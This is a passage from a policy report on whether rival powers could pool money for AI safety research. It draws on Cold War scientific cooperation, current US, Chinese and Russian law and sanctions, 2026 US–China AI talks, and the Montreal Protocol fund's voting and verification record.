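Soviet specialists had to learn how to use the instruments they received, and CERN's director-general argued in 1970 that they needed to spend time in Geneva to do so. The Soviet side therefore gained tacit knowledge as well as hardware from the agreement. CERN accepted this because it was getting access to a better accelerator than its own.

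The terms changed when the Soviet accelerator lost its lead. An American accelerator reached 200 GeV in 1972, and CERN was building a larger one. When Soviet physicists asked to use CERN's new machine, CERN requested a financial contribution, which it had not done in 1967, and they signed a new protocol in 1975. Separate laboratories can renegotiate like this without rewriting a founding treaty. China would have the most bargaining power if it could offer something Western researchers cannot get elsewhere, such as a chance to test Chinese models before release.

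Hof and colleagues argue that competition often encouraged this cooperation. American physicists worried that Europe was getting ahead of them in working with the Soviet Union, and in 1970 the head of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed a joint study group without Europe. His Soviet counterpart rejected it because Moscow gained more by dealing with both the Americans and the Europeans. China could also play an American AI safety programme off against a European one, and a single allied fund would make that harder.

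The arrangement survived several crises, including the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and it outlasted the Soviet Union. Russia and CERN signed a new agreement in April 2019, according to JINR's *Russia and CERN lay the ground for the “new era” of cooperation* (2019). After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states decided not to renew the agreement, and it expired in November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutions lost access to CERN.

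CERN kept its separate agreement with Dubna, which is formally an international organisation, although it is in Russia and Russia pays most of its costs. Critics can fairly call this a loophole, but it also allows some contact between the two scientific communities to continue.

A Western AI safety fund and a Chinese one could follow this model by signing five-year agreements on particular subjects, such as incident reporting or verification. Neither would vote on the other's budget or see its files, and each could let an agreement lapse without endangering its other research. They would lose the main advantage of pooling money, since no shared board could move it to the best project on either side. China would also need a fund of its own, which it does not yet have.

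### When one payer leaves

President Lyndon Johnson proposed an East–West institute in 1966 to improve relations with the Soviet bloc, and IIASA opened six years later. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) gives a detailed history from the American side. The negotiators planned a budget of $3 million, with $1 million each from the United States and the Soviet Union and $100,000 from each of the other ten founders.

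They divided control just as carefully. The Soviet Union chose the chairman of the council and the United States chose the director. The voting rules let either bloc stop a decision, although the council settled almost everything by consensus. Some early precautions were a nuisance. A Soviet deputy who was often in Moscow had to countersign every cheque, so the first director, Howard Raiffa, got the Ford Foundation to provide money he could spend at once.

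IIASA protected itself against spying by doing no confidential research. Raiffa kept no confidential files and never locked his office. He suspected that some of his staff worked for intelligence agencies but let them stay. McDonald thinks the Soviet and East European agents were probably there mostly to watch their own colleagues.

This did not protect the institute's reputation. In 1981 a British magazine accused IIASA's Soviet secretary of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it, but resigned and went home. The new Reagan administration was already trying to end American funding, which it said went to poor research and gave the United States too little in return. Congress restored the money, but the administration cut it again in its next budget, this time also citing national security.

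The National Academy of Sciences, which held the American membership in the institute, reviewed classified documents and still wanted to stay. The White House refused to let it in March 1982. Its letter cited both Soviet abuse of the institute and martial law in Poland, so worries about espionage were only part of the reason. Members of a safety fund that published everything might face a similar demand to withdraw during a crisis over Taiwan, even without evidence of a leak.

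IIASA survived partly because its members were scientific organisations rather than governments. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private body, took over the US membership in 1983 and raised $1.15 million, or 57% of what it owed. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as its 1982 dues. It had almost left that year because many in Moscow saw no reason to pay if the US government did not. Britain's Royal Society did leave, and French support began a long decline.

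McDonald also credits the institute's survival to its number of members, and doubts that an institute with only two would have lasted seven years without White House support. This is a practical reason to prefer a broad AI fund to an American–Chinese one.

By the same arithmetic, if the United States supplied a third of the hypothetical $500 million and then left, the fund would lose about $167 million a year. Private donors would need to give $95 million a year to cover 57% of that, a large but conceivable sum for the philanthropists who already support AI safety.

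From 1984 the US government was willing to consider paying for individual IIASA projects, but because of security checks, each proposal took 14 or 15 months to review. Other members resented the arrangement because they also wanted to pay less and choose which projects to fund. In 1987 the council lowered the official contributions to match what members were actually paying.

President George H. W. Bush decided to bring the US government back into IIASA at the end of 1989. His officials no longer saw a security reason to stay out, and he wanted research on climate change. By 2012 the members included China, Russia and the United States, according to the entry *International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)* (2013) in the Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science.

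IIASA's research justified at least some of this patience. The institute ran large studies of energy and food, and European governments used its computer model of acid rain when negotiating pollution cuts. It also gave eastern researchers unusual freedom. At an IIASA conference in 1983, Soviet scholars began publicly discussing the work of an economist whose theories Stalin had condemned half a century earlier.

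### Grants for a rival's scientists

The ISTC is the closest of the five cases to a pooled research fund. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create a centre in Moscow to pay these scientists for civilian research, and it began work in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*.

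Schweitzer (2012), the first executive director of the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), reports that by 2012 members had contributed more than $1 billion and over 30,000 former weapons scientists had taken part. ISTC's *Fact Sheet* gives a later total of more than $1.6 billion for over 4,500 projects, or roughly $350,000 each. Russian scientists received most of the grants, and Russia helped run the centre by sitting on its governing board with the main funders.

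The main evidence on whether the grants worked is a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes, reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Half of the sample had received Western grants, and 12% of them said they would consider it, compared with 25% of the rest, according to an account of Ball's lecture on the survey, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those who had only Russian ones.

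If the grants caused the whole difference, they changed the answer of about one recipient in eight. But the grants were not assigned at random. Scientists who already had friends and prospects in the West may have been both more likely to win one and less interested in moving to Iran.

The survey had other limits, so its finding is encouraging but far from proof. It measured what people said they would consider, not what they did. The nuclear ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the sample missed many of the people Western governments worried about most. The American programme that funded the ISTC also paid for the survey, and it had an interest in the result.

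Both sides also worried about what the centre might give away. Lincoln Daily News (2011) quoted a critic who thought the centre's support for institutes that still worked on weapons had probably undone any good it did. Another commentator in the same article replied that such institutes posed little threat because America and Russia were not on the verge of war. That reply looks complacent after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although nobody has shown that ISTC grants contributed to the weapons Russia used there.

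Russian officials had the opposite worry. They had opened once-secret institutes to foreign visitors when they badly needed money, and by 2006 they were saying the job was done. Schweitzer writes that Russia no longer wanted foreign programmes that reached into its security establishment, but thinks the decisive problem was probably that no one in government was willing to champion the centre. Its patron, the state nuclear company, had turned to more profitable work.

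Russia could leave the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) easily because its parliament had never ratified the founding agreement, which ran on a temporary basis for 18 years. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the withdrawal in August 2010, when 342 of the centre's 448 continuing projects were in Russia. The Moscow office closed in July 2015 and the headquarters moved to Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. The long notice period gave Russian projects time to finish, but in late 2012 the two sides were still discussing how Russian institutes could keep using the centre's equipment, or transfer it, without paying tax and customs duties.

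Russia cooperated in the 1990s because it was weak, and an AI fund could not count on the same weakness in China. The Chinese government can afford to pay its own safety researchers, though it has paid few independent ones so far. Foreign grants might still attract young scientists to the field and keep them in touch with colleagues abroad. For the programme to last, a Chinese ministry or major institute would need to gain something from it and be willing to defend it when relations were bad.

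### Rivals with terms of their own

INTELSAT began in August 1964 with the United States and a group of mostly allied countries. Members invested according to how much they expected to use the satellites, and they had votes in proportion to their investments. Comsat, a company that the US Congress had created, started with 61% of the votes, enough to outvote all the other members combined.

The Soviet Union could have joined INTELSAT, which was open to any member of the UN's telecommunications agency. But it made few international calls through Western networks, so it would have had only a small vote in a system that an American company ran. The Soviet Union proposed an alternative called Intersputnik in 1968, and nine socialist countries signed the founding agreement in 1971, with one vote each regardless of how much they paid.

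A rival may therefore build its own body even when it is not formally excluded. China might prefer its own body to an AI fund that invited it but weighted votes by money, especially now that Beijing has the World AI Cooperation Organization. Exclusion's role in the founding of the Dubna institute is less clear. CERN had turned the Soviet Union away, but Soviet officials already distrusted CERN and wanted an institute they could control.

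America's dominance annoyed its allies as well. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. France and West Germany built a communications satellite, Symphonie, but the United States would launch it only if it did not compete commercially with INTELSAT. This condition strengthened the case for an independent European rocket, which became Ariane. If the main contributor to an allied AI fund kept the best tools for itself, the other members might also look for alternatives.

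INTELSAT shared the safer part of satellite technology but not the more dangerous part. Members built ground stations to send and receive signals, and engineers from richer countries trained others to run them. A few countries kept control of the rockets, because a launch site for satellites could also help a country develop long-range missiles. Ground stations also carried risks, and in 1972 the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to selling them to China because they could improve its military communications.

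AI developers could make a similar division by sharing tests and monitoring tools but not the weights of their best models. This division would be harder to enforce because software is far easier to copy than a launch pad.

China joined INTELSAT in 1977, and Moscow followed in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Several other members of the rival Intersputnik also joined when INTELSAT offered better connections. This gives some support to starting an AI fund with allies and admitting China later, but the Soviet Union took 27 years to join. Running two satellite networks mostly wasted money, whereas a long split over AI safety could leave dangerous systems without adequate checks.

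### A project that is hard to leave

ITER, a fusion project, is the large project on which rival powers have worked together the longest. Mikhail Gorbachev suggested joint work on fusion to Ronald Reagan at their first summit, in November 1985. The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European Community began designing the reactor in 1988. China and South Korea joined in 2003 and India in 2005, and the seven members signed the final agreement in 2006.

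The seven members of ITER, the international fusion project, contribute mostly components rather than cash, so their own companies get the orders and learn from the work. Six of them, for example, made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets. All seven can use the knowledge the project produces. Sharing it is easier than it would be in AI, because nobody yet sells electricity from fusion, while AI companies already compete for customers.

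Dividing the work among members has made ITER slow and expensive. Parts from different countries have to fit together, and a fault in one can delay the rest. Members hoped to start experiments in about 2016, but ITER now plans to start research in 2034. An AI fund that promised each member a share of the contracts would probably choose weaker projects, though it would not have to fit them into one machine.

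The United States left the ITER fusion project during the design stage, in the late 1990s, and returned in 2003. To prevent a repeat, the final agreement barred members from withdrawing in the first ten years and requires any member that leaves later to pay its share of the construction costs. These rules do not guarantee payment on time. In 2008 the US Congress cut almost all of that year's planned contribution, though the United States remained a member.

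Russia remained a member of the ITER fusion project after invading Ukraine and continued to deliver components. CERN's members, who also condemned the invasion, ended their cooperation with Russia. The difference probably owes more to how the two projects were designed than to their members' attitudes. CERN could run its accelerator without Russia once an agreement expired, but ITER would have had to find new suppliers for specialised parts. This dependence kept ITER's members together but also limited how they could respond to Russia's conduct.

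Most of a safety fund's work would not require members to depend on each other in this way. If a Chinese team studying AI agents lost its grant, teams in other countries could continue the research. A verification device that both governments had to build and inspect would be more like ITER, because either government could stop the project by withdrawing.

Setup time may matter more for AI than it did for fusion. Twenty-one years passed between Gorbachev's suggestion and the ITER agreement. IIASA, with a budget of $3 million, took six years. CERN and the Soviet Union reached the Serpukhov agreement about 19 months after CERN's formal offer, because both laboratories already existed and neither had to settle who would control the other's budget. Frontier AI can change a great deal even in 19 months, so governments that want a shared fund could let existing institutes begin joint work on one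 or two subjects while they negotiate the rest.

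## Do current law and politics permit a shared fund?

No American or Chinese law bars the two countries from joining the same AI safety fund. China could pay in, vote and receive grants for open research, although American rules would keep some Chinese companies and many advanced chips out of the fund's projects. The bigger obstacle is political, because neither government has publicly proposed funding safety research jointly. For Russia, the first obstacle is legal, since sanctions block much of the money that would go to or from the country.

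### American law and China

The Wolf Amendment is the best-known American limit on scientific cooperation with China, but it is narrow. Congress has attached it to annual spending laws since 2011. It stops NASA, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Space Council from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. They can proceed only if Congress authorises the work or they certify in advance that it meets conditions including no risk of passing on sensitive technology. The amendment does not apply to the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, or to the National Science Foundation. The White House science office could not help plan an American–Chinese fund without such authorisation or certification, but it could probably take part in a multilateral fund with ten members.

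Officials sometimes apply the amendment too widely. In 2013 a NASA research centre turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on distant planets. Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the amendment, told NASA that the law did not cover such a meeting, and NASA reversed the decision. A fund could lose Chinese applicants in the same way if its administrators are too cautious.

Export controls matter more, because they cover software and technical know-how as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations exempt published technology and the results of fundamental research. Research counts as fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish it and have accepted no restrictions on it for commercial or national-security reasons. An American and a Chinese university could therefore jointly develop an open method for monitoring AI agents without a licence.

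The hypothetical fund in the first section could not always rely on this exemption, because it checks results for dangerous details before publishing them. If researchers agree that the board may withhold a result on security grounds, the exemption does not cover that result while the restriction lasts. Sharing it with a Chinese colleague would then require a licence if it fell into a controlled category. Many AI methods are not in a controlled category, so the problem would arise mainly in work on chips, cyberattacks or biological weapons.

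The same regulations apply inside the United States. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States. The law goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a scientist born in Shanghai who had become a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian. The rule would therefore affect Chinese scientists even if the fund excluded China.

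Some Chinese institutions face tighter limits. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that cannot receive controlled American items without a licence. It added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, in March. The list does not by itself prevent anyone from paying these organisations or publishing papers with them.

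US Treasury sanctions can prevent a fund from paying some Chinese companies. In December 2026 China's commerce ministry complained that the Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups and investment entities over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Such sanctions normally forbid Americans to deal with the target, so a fund with American members could not support those companies. The ministry also objected to proposed American rules on investment in China, but those should matter less because an ordinary research grant does not buy equity.

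The United States and China first signed a science agreement in 1979. In December 2024 they extended it for five years but limited it to basic research between government agencies. The US government said the agreement excluded critical and emerging technologies, and its 2024 list of those technologies includes AI and specifically names technologies for improving AI safety. The agreement therefore gives a shared fund no legal basis, though it does not stop universities or companies from working together outside it.

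American professors would also have to consider how a grant from the fund might affect their federal funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 denies federal research money to scientists who take part in certain recruitment programmes sponsored by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, though it makes allowances for open, reciprocal research. Applicants for federal grants must disclose foreign support, so a professor in Boston would have to report a grant from a fund that China helped to pay for. She would not automatically lose federal money, but she might turn down the grant to avoid questions about it.

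The United States could also join a fund and then leave. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the UN's climate science panel, its counterpart for biodiversity, the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research and the United Nations University. The list also included the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, a sister organisation of the ISTC, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists. It did not include the IAEA or ITER, where the United States sits beside both China and Russia. The order does not prevent the United States from joining new bodies, but Congress would have to provide the money for an AI fund, and a later president could withdraw.

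### Chinese law

China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, matters most for unpublished work. People with access to state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and limits continue for a time after they leave their jobs. The law also protects "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets but could still do harm if disclosed. A Chinese scientist may find it hard to know in advance whether an unpublished test result is a work secret.

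China's rules on sending data abroad leave more room for research. Since March 2024, data from academic cooperation can leave the country without a security review if it includes no personal information and no "important data", a category covering data whose misuse could endanger national security or the economy. Ordinary test questions and scores should not need approval, but a project that shared real users' conversations with an AI model might, and one that shared a map of weak points in the power grid almost certainly would.

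Some travel restrictions are unpublished. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. That advice either did not apply to everyone or did not last, since the Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI in October 2026.

Obeying one country may also get companies and funds into trouble in the other. On 30 November 2026 three American government bodies warned companies that, under new regulations, China could seize the assets of those that comply with American sanctions or export controls, and might stop some of their staff from entering or leaving the country (Sky News Arabia, 2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the regulations were defensive and did not target any country. If a fund rejected a Beijing laboratory for being on an American list, the Chinese government might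 treat this as compliance with foreign sanctions. Keeping the fund's money outside China would limit the damage but would not protect visiting staff.

### Russia and the sanctions

A fund with American members could not easily accept money from the Russian state. In February 2022 the US Treasury barred Americans from transactions involving Russia's finance ministry, central bank or national wealth fund. It made an exception for the official business of the United Nations and some other international bodies, so a fund inside the UN system might be able to take Russian money that an independent fund could not.

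Paying Russian scientists would be difficult too. In August 2022 the United States sanctioned Skoltech, a technology university near Moscow that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had helped set up. Joint work with a sanctioned institute can count as providing it with a service, even if the work is unpaid.

The European Union goes further on public funding. Since April 2022 it has barred support under EU and national programmes for Russian organisations that are more than half publicly owned or controlled, which include most of the country's leading universities. The exceptions include the ITER fusion project and exchanges of individuals. In 2025 the EU also restricted the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to Russia. Britain freezes the assets of people and organisations on its sanctions list and forbids anyone to make money available to them. In 2022 it announced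 that its public research bodies would fund no new collaborative projects with Russia.

None of these governments forbids its scientists from reading Russian papers or discussing published research with Russian colleagues. A fund could invite an unsanctioned Russian expert to do an unpaid review of a published verification method, but it would need legal advice on a paid contract.

| Rule | Does it bar payment? | Does it bar joint work? |
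|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | Only bilateral spending by three US bodies | Only bilateral work by the same bodies |
| US export controls | No | Not on open research, but controlled technology and chips need a licence |
| US sanctions on some Chinese AI companies | Yes, to those companies | Usually, with those companies |
| US–China science agreement | No | No, but it does not support AI research |
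| US research-security rules | Not usually | Not usually, but grantees must disclose foreign support |
| Chinese secrecy and data rules | No | Yes, if the work involves secrets or unapproved exports of protected data |
| US sanctions on Russia | Yes, from the finance ministry and to listed institutes | Often, with listed institutes |
| EU sanctions on Russia | Yes, public money for state-controlled bodies | Not in general, though they restrict computing and AI services |
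| UK sanctions on Russia | Yes, to listed people and organisations | Not in general, but public funders have stopped new projects |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said that month that the aim was to put American best practices and values in place and then roll them out to the world. He doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If the US sees China mainly as a recipient of American standards, it has little reason to give China a vote on what research a shared fund supports.

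United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the US-China AI dialogue in September. The Chinese commerce ministry said in a statement in Yicai that the round was part of the two countries' trade consultations. Trade and finance officials can exchange warnings about dangerous incidents, but a research fund would also need both countries' science agencies.

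When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing called them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The accounts otherwise nearly match, and neither mentions money or joint research.

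Even the incident channel will take work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Another expert suggested starting with those that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. If he is right, a pooled budget is not feasible for now.

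Bessent went a little further in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to proposing shared safety work. But each side would share practices it had developed with its own money, so they would be coordinating rather than pooling money.

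Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. In a speech there, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but also said it needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi told him that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

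A research fund does not regulate anyone, so Trump could support one without contradicting himself, but he is still unlikely to sponsor a new international AI body. Xi's statements are more compatible with a shared fund than Trump's, though Xi did not ask for one.

Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed to always keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. An unwritten understanding may still influence what the two armies do, but a fund could not operate without written terms, because its members have to know what they owe and what they will receive.

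The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News. By early December there were no public reports that it had taken place.

### The chip rule and Chinese suspicion

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence. Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

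The new rule could have a large effect. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* points out that the effect depends heavily on how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

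The rule could hinder a fund too. A fund that let Chinese grantees use its chips remotely might need an American licence, even if its data centre were in Singapore. The rule may also make Chinese companies less willing to use scarce computing power for safety tests.

China's commerce ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. But within days it extended a pause on its own controls on exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States. Both governments seem willing to keep talking during a dispute about technology. Their armed forces also held two rounds of talks in November on preventing crises and dangerous encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Talks are easy to continue, however, while a fund that depended on annual payments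 would let either side withhold its money.

Many in China see American interest in AI safety as part of an effort to hold the country back. Asia Times reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. They expected tighter controls on Chinese AI to follow, and the new chip rule has probably made that prediction seem more credible. Bessent gave them further evidence after Shenzhen when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the United States, accusations that Chinese companies copied American models make a partnership harder to defend in Congress.

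China has joined the talks despite the suspicion, which is weaker among Chinese scientists when the subject is safety rather than speed. At a forum in Hong Kong, Chinese experts rejected new calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for more caution in developing AI, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered above everything else. But Gong Ke, the head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. The experts also favoured cooperation with the United States on safety risks. Beijing would be more likely to accept a fund confined to standards and incident reporting than one whose supporters presented it as a step towards a slowdown.

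### What to expect from Miami

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, meet on 14 and 15 December at the Trump National Doral resort in Miami (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Trump and Xi are expected to meet there for the fourth time this year. Their agenda is already full because they still have to settle a set of tariff cuts. Their trade truce also expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

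The American hosts have also narrowed the G20's agenda. They did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who normally attend, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Greek site MyPortal. A government that wants the G20 to do less is unlikely to use it to launch an international research fund. Britain would be a more natural sponsor, since it takes over the presidency in 2027 and already runs the Alignment Project, but its priorities reported so far are mostly debt and development finance.

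Russia has returned to high-level diplomacy without joining the AI talks. Trump expects a senior Russian official in Miami but probably not Vladimir Putin, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint statement in November, which The Korea Times says covered UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts. Better relations could lead Washington to ease its sanctions on Russia, but European members of a fund would still have to follow their own.

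### A fund without the United States, or without either power

Other governments could start a shared fund without the United States. Britain and China have jointly funded research before, through a partnership fund they set up in 2014. A new fund with British, Canadian, Japanese and Chinese money could support open work on testing methods, incident reporting and safeguards for open-weight models. Its researchers could download and study Kimi K3.1 Pro without asking the United States or China for permission.

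American law would still affect such a fund. Export controls apply to many American chips wherever they are, and American donors such as Anthropic or Amazon would remain bound by Treasury sanctions. The American government would also be unlikely to trust the fund's verification methods. Allied governments might hesitate because they depend on the United States for security and for most of the best models and chips.

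A fund without the United States or China would avoid most of these quarrels but have less money. If the United States had been expected to pay 40% of the hypothetical $500 million and China 10%, the other members would have $250 million a year, enough for 125 average grants and 25 times what the AI Safety Fund started with. The remaining members could test open-weight models from both countries, support independent researchers and build prototypes of verification devices.

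They could not force American or Chinese companies to hand over unreleased models, or force either government to accept a device. But they could publish the designs and invite experts from both countries to look for flaws. Current law would mostly allow this if the work stayed open and used no controlled technology.

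## How could money and votes be arranged if rivals joined?

China already pays into several international funds, and it has received more than any other country from the fund that helps poorer states protect the ozone layer. This record suggests that an AI safety fund could collect a Chinese contribution and make grants in China, provided it paid the grants in instalments and had people outside China check the results. It is harder to design voting rules that neither Washington nor Beijing could use to paralyse the fund.

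### China as a payer

UN members must contribute to the organization's regular budget, mainly in proportion to national income. The Japan Times (2024) reported that China's share rose by 4.75 percentage points to 20.004% for 2025–27, its first time above 20%. The United States pays 22%, the maximum for any country. Russia's share is 2.094%, according to the United Nations. If an AI fund used the same shares, China would pay nearly as much as the United States and almost ten times as much as Russia.

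Each country has one vote on the UN budget, however much it pays, and the budget needs a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*. China has therefore accepted, at least at the UN, paying a fifth of the costs without controlling how the money is spent.

China often gives much less when it can choose the amount. By the end of 2025, it had given $99 million to The Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, making it the 22nd-largest government donor. It pledged $18 million for 2023–25. China was a founding contributor to The Pandemic Fund, which the G20 launched in November 2022, according to KFF's *The New Pandemic Fund*. But it was not among the seven governments that announced new pledges at the fund's later fundraising event, where the United States reaffirmed a pledge of up to $667 million.

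The World Health Organization (WHO) is an exception. In May 2025, four months after President Trump announced that the United States would leave, China pledged $500 million over five years. The American withdrawal had left a $600 million gap in the WHO's budget, according to Caixin Global's *$500 million pledge makes China top WHO donor after US withdrawal* (2025). Trivium China's *Beijing pledges USD 500 million in additional funding for World Health Organization* (2025) notes that the pledge may have included a 20% rise in compulsory dues, in which case China promised less new money than it seemed. Still, the timing suggests that when one great power leaves an organisation, its rival may see a chance to gain standing by paying more.

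An AI fund would probably get more money from China by charging members on a compulsory scale than by appealing for donations. If China gave $6 million a year, it would pay for three of the imaginary fund's average grants, whereas a fifth of the $500 million budget would pay for 50.

Members do not always pay compulsory contributions, and recently the United States has been the bigger risk. It paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025, and its unpaid bills reached nearly $2.2 billion, according to the Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the UN. The shortage was worse because the UN had to return unspent money to its members, including money that some of them had never paid. In June 2026 the General Assembly barred members from demanding such refunds before paying what they owed (The Manila Times, 2026). An AI fund should have this rule from the start.

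### China as a recipient

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set deadlines for ending the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China refused to join at first. Its planning ministry feared that the treaty would hold back the economy, and its chemical ministry worried about its new factories. The ministry responsible for refrigerators favored joining, because the Protocol's members could not buy Chinese refrigerators that contained the banned chemicals unless China joined.

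The ministries eventually agreed that China would join if richer countries helped pay. Chinese delegates proposed an international fund in 1989 and lobbied for it with India, according to Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. Governments created the Multilateral Fund in London the following year, and China ratified the London terms in June 1991.

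The fund gave part of the Chinese government a reason to care about the treaty. The environment agency set up an office to manage the projects, and by 1999 the office had more than 40 employees. Its officials controlled grants and could train and travel abroad, so they wanted the programme to succeed. The centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists had no such supporters in the Russian government by the time Russia left.

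The early results were poor. In 1996 China's production of the chemicals was 94% above its own target and its consumption was 65% above. Industrial ministries often reported inaccurate figures, and they had a reason to overstate their industries' use because higher figures could bring in more money. The environment agency had also left out the local offices that normally enforced its rules. It brought them in from 1997, and by the end of 1999 China had met the Protocol's first binding limits ahead of the deadlines.

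In July 2011 the fund agreed to give China $265 million to reduce its use of HCFCs, a later group of ozone-damaging chemicals (IISD (2011)). In April 2013 it committed up to $385 million more to end Chinese production of them by 2030 (IISD (2013)). China was to receive only $95 million of the $385 million over the first four years, and the fund would verify its progress before awarding more, according to UNEP (2013), the UN's environment programme. The fund had paid out about $3.9 billion across all countries by 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

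Fourteen countries sit on the committee that approves the spending, seven from the richer states that pay and seven from the developing states that can receive grants. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, according to UNEP's *Executive Committee*. When all 14 vote, that means ten votes, with at least four from each group. Any five members, or any four from the same group, can therefore block a proposal, but no country can block one alone. The United States and China both sat on the committee in 2025, according to UNEP.

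### How outsiders caught the cheating

China had promised to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. In May 2018, American and European scientists reported that global emissions of the gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2013, give or take 5,000. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes what followed.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted 21 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces, and 18 said they used CFC-11. At the next Protocol meeting, the Chinese delegation called the group's report baseless but praised the scientists' work. Japan warned that it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at the same level if illegal production continued in countries that received money from the fund.

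Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then traced much of the global rise in emissions to eastern China. They measured the air at stations in South Korea and Japan and used weather models to work out where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, give or take 3,000 tonnes. This increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. They could not tell where the rest came from because much of the world has too few monitoring stations.

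Chinese officials had meanwhile inspected 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in the products of ten and discovered two production sites with 29.9 tonnes between them, less than half a percent of the estimated yearly increase. China admitted that its monitoring was "extremely weak" and ran a second inspection campaign in 2019 with portable detectors.

Eastern China's emissions then fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, according to measurements from the same two stations. That was roughly 10,000 tonnes below the level of 2014–17 and also below the 7,200 tonnes a year of 2008–12. The exposure and the inspections probably helped, but production seems to have begun falling in 2017 or 2018, so some of the decline may have started before them.

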